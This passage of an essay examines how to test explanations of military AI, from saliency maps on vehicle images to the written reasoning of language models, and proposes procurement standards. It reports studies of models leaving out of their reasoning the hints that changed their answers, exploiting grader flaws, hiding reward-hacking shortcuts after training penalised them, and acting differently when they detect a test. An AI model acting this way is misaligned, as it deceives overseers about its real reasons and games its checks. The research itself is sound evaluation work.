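Removing the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, reversed the ranking. The edge detector was then among the best methods, although it does not use the model. Even filling the gaps with random colours instead of an average colour changed which method ranked first.

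Tomsett and colleagues also report a finding about single pictures that is more serious for an officer. They used a statistic that equals 1 when a test ranks the methods identically on every picture and 0 when the rankings are random. Analysts often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. A method's good average is therefore weak evidence that its map of a particular truck is accurate. The study covered one modest classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not a general law.

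Deletion can mislead because it creates pictures unlike any in training. If a grey rectangle covers the tube on a launcher's bed, the score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the loss of the tube. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods with different kinds of fill and found that their ranking depended heavily on the fill. None of the fills tested both removed the information and kept the picture similar to the training data. With most of them, the classifier confidently named a class even when the picture contained only fill.

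The problem arises even in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose

$$z = 3 \times \text{tube brightness} + 1 \times \text{wall brightness}$$

and the tube's brightness is 0.1 and the wall's 0.8. Setting each to zero lowers $z$ by 0.3 for the tube and 0.8 for the wall, so the wall seems more important. Adding 0.5 to each instead changes $z$ by 1.5 for the tube and 0.5 for the wall, so the tube does. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Both results are true, but they answer different questions, and a supplier could choose the fill that favours its own method.

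Adding pixels to an empty picture gives steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score in that test comes from pictures that are still very unlike the training data. A supplier can also tune an explanation method to the test. Kavak and Wachinger describe a method whose developers trained part of it on the same deletion-and-insertion score they later used to evaluate it.

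One remedy is to train the classifier on partly masked pictures from the start, so that a masked truck resembles its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this a condition of a valid test. The buyer would have to request this training before it began. The training might still not be enough, because an altered picture can produce the expected score by a different route through the network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares both the network's outputs and its internal values for the altered and original pictures.

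### Retraining after deletion

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to delete the marked pixels from every image in the dataset and train a new model on what remains. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as "remove and retrain" (ROAR). The new model has been trained on images with gaps, so if its accuracy falls, the missing pixels must have contained useful information.

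Some well-known explanation methods do badly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that deleting the 70% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or a version of SHAP, then retraining the model, did not reduce its accuracy. Grad-CAM did better on the same test.

That doesn't prove that the three methods were wrong about the original model. If both the tube and the wall identify launchers, a new model trained without the tube can still use the wall and stay accurate, even though the original model relied on the tube. The benchmark paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. The test therefore measures the information in an army's pictures, and only indirectly the classifier it has bought. It also rates a method as a whole, so it can't show whether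 the particular map on an officer's screen is correct.

The computation needed for retraining is another obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion with three repeats. This required training 120 models, so the researchers had to use small pictures. A test called ROAD needs less computation because it avoids retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) finds that both tests favour blurry maps. The 2021 experiment fits that finding, since the researchers improved their own method's result just by smoothing its maps.

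### Planting a false cue

Testers can build a classifier with a known fault, which gives them something closer to a known right answer to check explanations against. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed its predictions to graduate students, first without explanations and then with them, and concluded that the explanations helped the students see why they should not trust it. The sample was small, and all the students had taken a course in machine learning.

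An army could do the same with the truck classifier. Developers would add a small grey square to the corner of every launcher picture, train a copy of the model, and confirm that adding the square to a picture of a tanker raises the launcher score. They would then check whether the saliency map marks the square. They need the confirmation because a map that does not mark the square could be right if the model had not learned to use it.

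Planted cues are usually simpler than real ones, so a method that finds a grey square may miss a classifier's reliance on a certain texture of sand. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create images with known correct maps, but they could do so only for very simple models, and the results didn't match what they saw with more complex ones.

### Radar, infrared and overhead images

MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that Sandia National Laboratory collected in the 1990s, contains an accidental false cue, because the ground around the vehicles differs slightly from one type of vehicle to another. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the background, and used Shapley attribution to measure how much each region contributed to the model's output. With only three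 regions, the exact Shapley values can be calculated from eight runs of the model per image.

The background received between 27% and 50% of the credit across eight models. The most accurate model classified 98.2% of the test images correctly, but 49.7% of its credit went to the background and only 27.4% to the vehicle. In another model, the vehicle counted against the correct answer for four of the ten vehicle types. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem because the test images came from similar scenes.

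Li and colleagues also tested the suspected cause of this finding by randomly varying the brightness of the background so that it no longer indicated the type of vehicle. The background's share of the credit fell, although larger models still used its texture. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers could beat chance on patches of MSTAR background that contained no vehicle. Together, these results make a much stronger case than a map alone would. They come from an old public dataset, however, and are not direct evidence about the classifiers that armed forces now use.

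*PAHD* (2024) describes one error in which a radar classifier confidently mistook a BTR-70, a Soviet-designed troop carrier, for a BMP-2, and the pixels marked as important were scattered over the background. The paper sensibly advises decision-makers to be wary of such cases, but Li and colleagues found that models that were nearly always right also relied heavily on the background, so a map that marks the background is not a reliable sign that the answer is wrong. A map concentrated on the vehicle does not show that the answer is right either.

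*Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models that accept images and text on 680 multiple-choice questions about infrared images. On average, 36.9% of the correct answers came with explanations that failed the researchers' test for suitable evidence. Some cited colour or headlight reflections. The strongest models' explanations failed much less often.

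This measures whether an explanation cites good evidence, not whether the model used that evidence. As a remedy, Huang and colleagues had software rewrite the explanations without changing any answers. In a smaller trial, this raised the share of correct answers with acceptable explanations from 87.5% to 93.9%. Because the answers were already settled, the rewriting could make the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

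Researchers use the same general methods on overhead images. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) lists work that applies Grad-CAM and SHAP to object detectors for drone images. A good result on photographs of pets and flowers is weak evidence that these methods will work on a truck 40 pixels long, so an army would need to repeat the checks on its own imagery.

### When methods disagree

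Running several explanation methods on the same image is easy and doesn't require a known right answer. *qZACH-ViT* shows a medical scan where different methods gave very different explanations of the same prediction, some highlighting a narrow region near the bottom and others a diffuse area. An officer who saw only one of these maps could not tell from it that the methods disagreed.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the example with heat and shape, removing heat from the complete picture lowers the score by 0.4, adding heat to an empty picture raises it by 0.2, and Shapley attribution assigns heat 0.3. All three figures describe the model correctly. An officer who wants to know what would happen if the heat reading were false needs the first figure, 0.4.

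Agreement can also mislead, because some methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share the same basic form, and Adebayo and colleagues cite proofs that some methods become identical in certain networks. If three such methods all mark the tube, they may amount to one piece of evidence. Methods may also agree more about a whole class than about one picture. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined maps from many pictures of chihuahuas and found that six methods largely agreed. That would be more useful to a tester looking for a general reliance on walls than to an officer judging one truck. People can also manipulate explanations, so agreement is weaker evidence when the supplier has chosen the methods.

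Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfectly faithful explanations to remain out of reach, and proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) describes one way to do this. The user chooses how often an explanation must preserve the model's prediction, and the software looks for a set of pixels that is enough to do so, whatever the rest of the image contains. Alkhatib and Lowry tested this with five explanation methods on six image datasets, and FastSHAP did best. The software sets its threshold using sample images, so the chosen level may not hold when conditions differ from those in the samples, such as after an enemy moves its launchers into orchards.

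## Checking the reasons that language models write

An image classifier needs a separate method to explain its output, but a language model can write its own reasons. Command software now includes language models, so an officer looking at the truck may receive a paragraph that mentions the tube, a radio intercept and the history of the yard. The model writes that paragraph as it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. This process does not guarantee that the reasons match whatever produced the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on such explanations, adds that a faithful explanation does not make the answer correct, since it may accurately describe bad reasoning.

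### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a language model's written reasons with a hint test. They ask a question, record the answer, and ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the answer in the cue, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Suppose a model reads a file on the truck and answers "fuel tanker". Testers add one line, saying that a colonel believes it is a launcher, and the answer becomes "launcher". If the new reasoning discusses only the tube, it has left out the one thing that the testers know made a difference. Over many questions, the score is

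$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A), and in another they suggested an answer. The models followed these cues, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons.

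Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write out long working before they answer. Anthropic tested two of them in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. In a further experiment, models learned during training to exploit flaws in how their answers were graded, and their reasoning usually mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

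### Better scores, and how much depends on the judge

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

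The higher scores are not clear evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the supplier may have updated the model.

Young's data show how much the judge matters. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

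| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

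A model might mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgement, but the main judge might not. A supplier could therefore report 97% or 54% for the same outputs, and a buyer who asked only for "the faithfulness score" could not tell which standard the supplier had used.

Models were least likely to acknowledge an expert's opinion or the system's own earlier answer, by the main judge's count. These are the two hints that most resemble what a system would encounter daily in a headquarters. If last week's assessment called the truck a launcher, the system may repeat the label this week because of that assessment but give only the tube as its reason.

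Hint tests cover only the influences that testers think to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another sign of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model writes reasons for giving two questions the same answer when those answers contradict each other. Testers could ask whether truck A is more likely than truck B to be a launcher, then swap the trucks and see whether the model writes reasons for "yes" both times. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than earlier ones, but not entirely faithful.

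### The working, the answer and the follow-up question

A reasoning model writes both its working and a shorter answer for the user. An officer may see only the answer, and suppliers of closed models usually withhold the full working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used keywords to search both texts for mentions of a hint in 10,506 cases. It found mentions in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the working in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

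The search was crude because its keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation". These can appear in long working without referring to the hint, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But accidental matches can't explain the result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers contained none of the keywords in any of 819 cases, so someone reading only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint.

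An officer could also ask the model afterwards why it recommended the truck. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such follow-up questions on three models. They asked each model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning as if the model had written it. One inserted sentence gave a reason to leave out Einstein.

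The expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion and in 7% to 44% with it, depending on the model and the reason. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer.

The researchers then asked each model why the name was missing. When the inserted reason was plausible, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had adopted Einstein's name, the models gave that reason 14% to 71% of the time. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, they gave it 1% to 18% of the time. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields.

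The insertions were stranger than most of what a model would write unprompted, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use. They still suggest that an officer should trust an explanation written after the answer less than reasoning written before it. The model writes the later explanation as new text, and may do so without using the part of the record that affected its answer.

### Influences inside retrieved documents

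Most hint tests put the cue in the user's question, but command software also gives a model emails, reports and database entries. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave each model a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and signs of the user's political or ethical preferences. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request that the model's software sends to another program).

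When an answer matched the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer if the cue had come through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning was also less likely to mention such a decision when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

Some of that difference may come from chance. Each preference had two sides, so an answer could match one by luck, with no tailoring to report. If cues in tool results influenced the answers less, a larger share of the matches would have been lucky.

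Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because silent tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message, which is not a real improvement. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

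Gema and colleagues also had another language model look for tailored answers. Given a tailored and an untailored case, it rated the tailored one higher a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the question and answer raised this rate by less than two percentage points when the cues were in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when they came from tools.

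These questions were about values, not about identifying vehicles. But if a staff officer's email in the file about the truck calls the yard "obviously a missile site", the email could influence the recommendation in much the same way, and the model's written reasoning may not mention it.

### Reasons that predict behaviour

Some evidence also supports the reasons that models write. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models are no longer misled by the hints. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

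If a model calls a truck a launcher because of its tube, for example, an observer should expect a different answer for a similar truck without one. The researchers had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of its answer in one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case, such as a patient who differs in one or two details. They scored explanations by the share of the observer's errors that they eliminated. An observer who improves from 80% to 86% accuracy makes 14 errors per hundred instead of 20, for a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped, with scores from 11%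 to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its own answer contains some information that an outsider's account lacks.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

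The rate was about 7% for the most advanced models. If it were the same for targeting, about 70 of every 1,000 explanations would seriously mislead a reader about how the model would treat a similar target, and the reader couldn't tell from the text which ones. The observers were also language models, so the study doesn't show how much officers would learn from the same explanations.

*Walk the Talk?*, a 2025 paper, compares the concepts that most affect a language model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. For the truck, testers could change the tube's length, the yard's owner and the date of the intercept, note which changes alter the answer, and check whether the explanation mentioned those details. Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses the effects of combinations and can produce cases that make no sense. According to *Enhancing Understanding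 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all such tests rely on proxies, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

### When training rewards good-looking reasons

Trying to solve the problem by training the model until reviewers are happy with its reasons can go wrong for a buyer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes.

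The reasoning left out 11.2% of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. A passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would therefore have thought the problem was shrinking. If the signs reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left out of the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

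The result came from one small run, separate from Google's production models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models. But in a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores higher. If training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by not using them or by not mentioning them. If shortcuts still raise the score, using them without mentioning them scores higher. This can happen without the developers or the model intending to deceive anyone.

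An army that trained a targeting model on reviewers' ratings would create a similar incentive. Reviewers would probably prefer "the truck carries a long tube" to "the colonel's email calls this a missile site". The model could learn to write about the tube while still relying on the email. Ratings would rise, and the buyer might conclude that the model now reasons better. Google's run tested a penalty, not a reward for popular reasons, but both encourage text that satisfies its reader.

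Google cites the result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A buyer could follow the same policy by leaving the reasoning unscored in training and having the model write a separate, readable summary for officers. The summary would help officers find evidence quickly, but it would not be a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Young suggests that ordinary training may already cause models to leave hints out of their visible answers, because it often rewards only the answer, but he did not test this.

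### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that each respond to a recognisable pattern. They then traced how the features affected one another.

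One path in the model estimated the total, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools. That method is correct, but the model had not used it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add by whatever method gave correct answers.

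Researchers can check such a tracing by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. This gives stronger evidence than anything in the model's own account, but it takes a lot of work. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse. The substitute also left part of the calculation unexplained. A file on the truck could run to thousands of words, and the recommendation might depend on any of them.

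By late 2026 Anthropic was examining model internals across whole sets of transcripts. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company assessed its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice.

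An officer would want a similar link between something inside the model and a particular recommendation. But the score depends on how a judge interprets the readings, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found strong internal activity associated with flattery and deception when models gave unrelated reasons for a missing name, but this correlation does not prove why the models gave those reasons.

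All of this work requires access to a model's internals, so an army that rents a closed model would have to rely on the supplier's findings. None of these methods can yet give an officer a verified account of why a leading model picked a particular truck.

### Causal reasons and cited evidence

Suppose the model's paragraph on the truck makes the claims in the table. (The example is invented.)

| Claim | How to check it | What the officer finds |
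|---|---|---|
| This morning's image shows a tube about 11 metres long | Open the image and measure | The tube is there, and 11 metres is right |
| An intercept from Tuesday reports a launcher entering the yard | Read the transcript | It mentions a "long vehicle" but no yard |
| The database lists the yard as a missile storage site | Open the entry | It does, but the last check was nine years ago |
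| The model recommended the truck for these reasons | No document can settle this | Unknown |

The first three claims are about the world, so the officer can verify them without knowing anything about the model. For each one, the officer checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The intercept exists but doesn't support the claim, an error that a list of working links would not reveal. The officer is left with a tube, an ambiguous message and an old record, which is a much weaker case than the paragraph suggested. The officer can reach that conclusion even if the colonel's email actually caused the recommendation.

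Software can do some of the checking of reasons that language models write. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tests a system for industrial faults in which fixed detection programs identify the cause and a language model only puts it into words. The programs identified the cause correctly in 90% of 260 incidents, while four language models given the same evidence did so in 47% to 59%. When the models only wrote the explanations, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed six automatic checks against the evidence.

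The author also read 50 explanations and rated 46 of them faithful to the evidence. The sample is small, but its 8% failure rate, compared with 0.3% in the automatic checks, suggests that the checks miss some errors.

The same division of work would suit the points table for launchers. The decision would come from the table, and the language model would list which features scored points, so the officer could check the text against the calculation. If the decision came from an opaque classifier instead, the language model could report the score of 0.9 accurately but would have no access to the reason for it.

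Checking citations also cannot show what the model left out. The software may have retrieved 12 documents and cited three, and one of the other nine may be a water company's permit to store pipes in the yard. To find it, the officer needs to see the full list of retrieved documents and run their own search in case the software missed something. The officer also needs to know whether the cited sources are independent of one another.

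A hidden influence can also affect which targets reach the officer. If 100 trucks have similar tubes and similar records, and the model recommends only the ten that appear in the colonel's email, an officer who checks every citation will find each one accurate. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares those ten with the 90 that the model did not recommend despite similar evidence.

Staff can partly test the causal claim by removing the intercept from the file, running the model several times, and seeing how often the recommendation changes. If the recommendation never changes, the intercept was probably not necessary, although another document may have made up for its absence. Staff can repeat the test with every document in the file, including the colonel's email, but they cannot use it to check for influences from the model's training.

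## What a testable minimum standard could require

A tester cannot pass or fail a system on the requirement "the system shall be explainable", because it does not specify who must understand which output, how to check whether they do, or what result is good enough. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) states that there is no universally applicable definition of an explainable system and no general guide to building one. It cites an analysis of the EU AI Act which found the Act's rules too abstract to turn easily into metrics, and it proposes making correctness part of the definition of an explanation. Engineers have nevertheless broken explainability into smaller parts, some of which can be tested now.

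### Civilian and defence technical standards

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, divide explainability into four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- Meaningful: the intended reader understands them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
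- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

The explanation principle alone requires very little. Phillips and colleagues attach no measure of quality to it, so a caption under the truck reading "launcher, because of the tube" would satisfy it even if the caption were false. They wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy. Tests of faithfulness still often give conflicting results, so a standard has to specify both the test and the pass mark.

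Knowledge limits are the easiest of the four to test. Phillips and colleagues imagine a user showing a bird classifier an apple, or a bird too blurred to identify. The classifier should decline to name a species and explain why. A tester can run it on thousands of such pictures without looking inside the model or interviewing anyone.

IEEE 7001 is a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At each level, the tester checks whether a particular feature is present. The table shows the paper's abbreviated levels for robots.

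| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the situation before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in a standard format, plus high-level decisions |
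| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The final standard has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

It is easy to check whether a feature is present, but a language model that invented an answer to every "why" would still have the function that level 3 requires. The draft defines transparency as honest information, but the user levels in the table don't test for honesty. A system also complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so an autonomous weapon with a manual but no recorder could be labelled compliant. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and want a level reported for every group. In their example of a hospital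 cleaning robot, the designers also justify in writing why it doesn't need the higher levels, a practice armies could usefully copy.

A buyer also has to specify the kind of explanation. Sheh and Monteath sort explanations by source (the model's own calculation or a later rationalisation), depth (only how the model used the input, or also how training produced the model) and scope (one decision or general behaviour). An army could require explanations of single outputs for the officer, and explanations that go back to the training data for developers and investigators. Testers would have to check the source by examining the software's design, because they can't identify it from the explanation's text. The standard would also have to limit the length of explanations drawn from the model's own calculation, since a printout of every weight would otherwise qualify.

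Defence standards are more exact about testing than about explanation. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory rules and "should" for recommended practice. Staff must demonstrate that a system works across its approved conditions, including realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. Every model must come with information that lets people use it with an understanding of the risks. But the directive only recommends that designers make models interpretable, with explanations and measures of uncertainty. It acknowledges that explaining an individual decision may be impossible and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. A system with thorough tests and good documentation could probably comply without explaining any single output.

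The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists explainability among 45 properties for assessing risk. It recommends timely explanations that don't overburden the user. It also describes six phases of testing, from setting requirements to final validation, but sets no pass mark for an explanation.

In February 2023, NATO began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). Its announcement highlighted governability, traceability and reliability, but not explainability. The British directive still described the standard as under development in November 2024, and NATO does not appear to have published it since.

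### Disclosing data, failures and limits

The least demanding rule would require suppliers to disclose what they trained a system on, where it has failed, and when users should not rely on it. For the truck classifier, to use invented figures, a supplier might disclose that 90% of the launchers in the training pictures stood in walled yards, compared with 4% of the other vehicles. A tester who read that would know to test the classifier on launchers outside walled yards. Disclosure can help testers find a fault that affects a whole class of pictures, but it won't reveal an isolated error on one truck.

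The supplier would have to count features of the training data that nobody had counted before. An enemy could use the resulting list to decide where to park its vehicles, so the army would have to classify parts of it, and some of the officers who need the list might then lack the clearance to read those parts.

A supplier could technically comply by writing "accuracy may decline in adverse conditions", or by listing the one important limit among 400 others. It could also truthfully report no known failures because it hadn't looked for any. Two additions to the standard would make such evasion harder. The contract could require the software to detect when an input falls outside its stated limits and withhold its answer, so the supplier would have to state those limits precisely enough to program. The army's own testers could also search for failures, and the supplier could pay a penalty for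 any serious one it should have found.

### Information with every recommendation

A second design would specify what must appear on the screen beside each output. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by a German defence manufacturer and a research institute, sketches such a screen for a submarine's periscope. When the classifier isn't confident enough in any label, the operator sees a warning requesting help and can then view a separate heatmap for each candidate label. In the paper's example, the classifier gives an ambiguous result for a fishing boat, and the heatmaps show that the boat's harpoon raised the score for "military".

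Showing a map for every label lets the operator see when the maps are all alike, as they were for the husky and the flute. However, the fishing boat scenario comes from a paper partly written by a vendor, and nobody measured whether operators would understand the maps or whether the maps were faithful to the model.

For the truck, the age of each source and a warning about unfamiliar conditions are the information most likely to reveal an error. If they took 30 seconds to read per target, 1,000 targets a day would take about eight staff hours, compared with 83 for a page that takes five minutes. More detailed explanations also carry a security risk. An enemy with a captured terminal could request them repeatedly, and Phillips and colleagues warn that someone who collects enough explanations may be able to work out how the system operates.

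A supplier could technically comply by showing the date in small grey type, or by adding a button that opens a fluent paragraph from a language model. A supplier worried about blame could put a warning on every output. Testers should therefore measure warnings as they would any other alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and warnings appear on 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. The officer would see 135 warnings, of which 40, or about 30%, would mark real errors, compared with 5% if every output carried a warning.

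### Testing the operators

A standard could require officers to catch the system's errors at a set rate, instead of specifying an explanation the system must give. Testers would plant errors, as researchers do, but on the army's own screens and at its real pace. The test would detect failures whether they came from automation bias, overload, poor training or bad screen design. It would also be fair to Wood's position, since a well-trained crew could pass without explanations.

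In a related test, officers would look at new pictures and predict whether the classifier will label each one correctly. An officer who knows that it often makes mistakes on pictures of orchards should do better than chance. Neither test shows that an explanation is faithful, because officers can perform well with a false one.

The main burden is officers' time. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in use, a test with 100 planted errors at that rate needs 2,000 outputs. Divided among 20 officers, that is 100 outputs each, which would take each officer almost 17 hours at ten minutes per output. Testers could save time by making a fifth of the outputs wrong, but this would make officers more alert, and the result would be a poor guide to how well an officer catches errors after weeks without seeing one.

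A supplier or an ambitious unit could pass the test by planting obvious errors, choosing the best officers, or announcing the test a month ahead. An independent tester should choose the errors from the classifier's real mistakes and pick the officers at random. Some airports test their staff during ordinary shifts by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, but an army should use recorded cases on a separate system because a fake launcher in a live target list could lead to a real strike.

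### Readable models unless the supplier earns a waiver

The strictest design would make interpretable models the default and require suppliers to justify anything else. A tester could then see, for example, that a ranking program gave three points for a wall. The British directive has the beginnings of such a rule. For major and higher-risk systems, it calls for recorded arguments about the risks of using AI instead of other approaches.

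This default would often reduce accuracy only slightly for a program that ranks targets from a table. It might reduce accuracy more for images, and for language it would currently rule out every capable model, so waivers would be routine. A supplier applying for a waiver should have to build the best readable alternative it can and report both models' results on the same test.

The supplier has a strong incentive to build the readable alternative badly. It could spend a year on the opaque model and an afternoon on the points table, then report a performance gap of 12 percentage points. To guard against this, an army could give the training data to another team and pay it a bonus if its readable model came within an agreed margin of the opaque model's performance.

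Suppliers could also use the word "interpretable" for a list of 3,000 rules, or for a short table whose inputs come from an opaque network. A practical check would be whether trained officers, given a copy of the model and ten cases, can calculate its outputs by hand. Any opaque network that supplies inputs to the table would need separate tests.

### Stakes, time and reversibility

Requirements should be stricter the more harm a wrong output could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. Applying all of them to software that sorts spare parts would waste effort. The time available should affect when people receive the explanation. The table gives one possible arrangement.

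| Use of the output | Can people undo a mistake? | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a drone for another look | Usually | Disclosed limits and a tested score |
| Striking a fixed site after days of planning | No | All four designs, plus independent evidence about the target |
| Striking a truck that may leave in 30 minutes | No | The same tests at that pace, short on-screen information, plus independent evidence |
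| Firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile | No | Tests and explanations before deployment, preset limits, an off switch and a full log |

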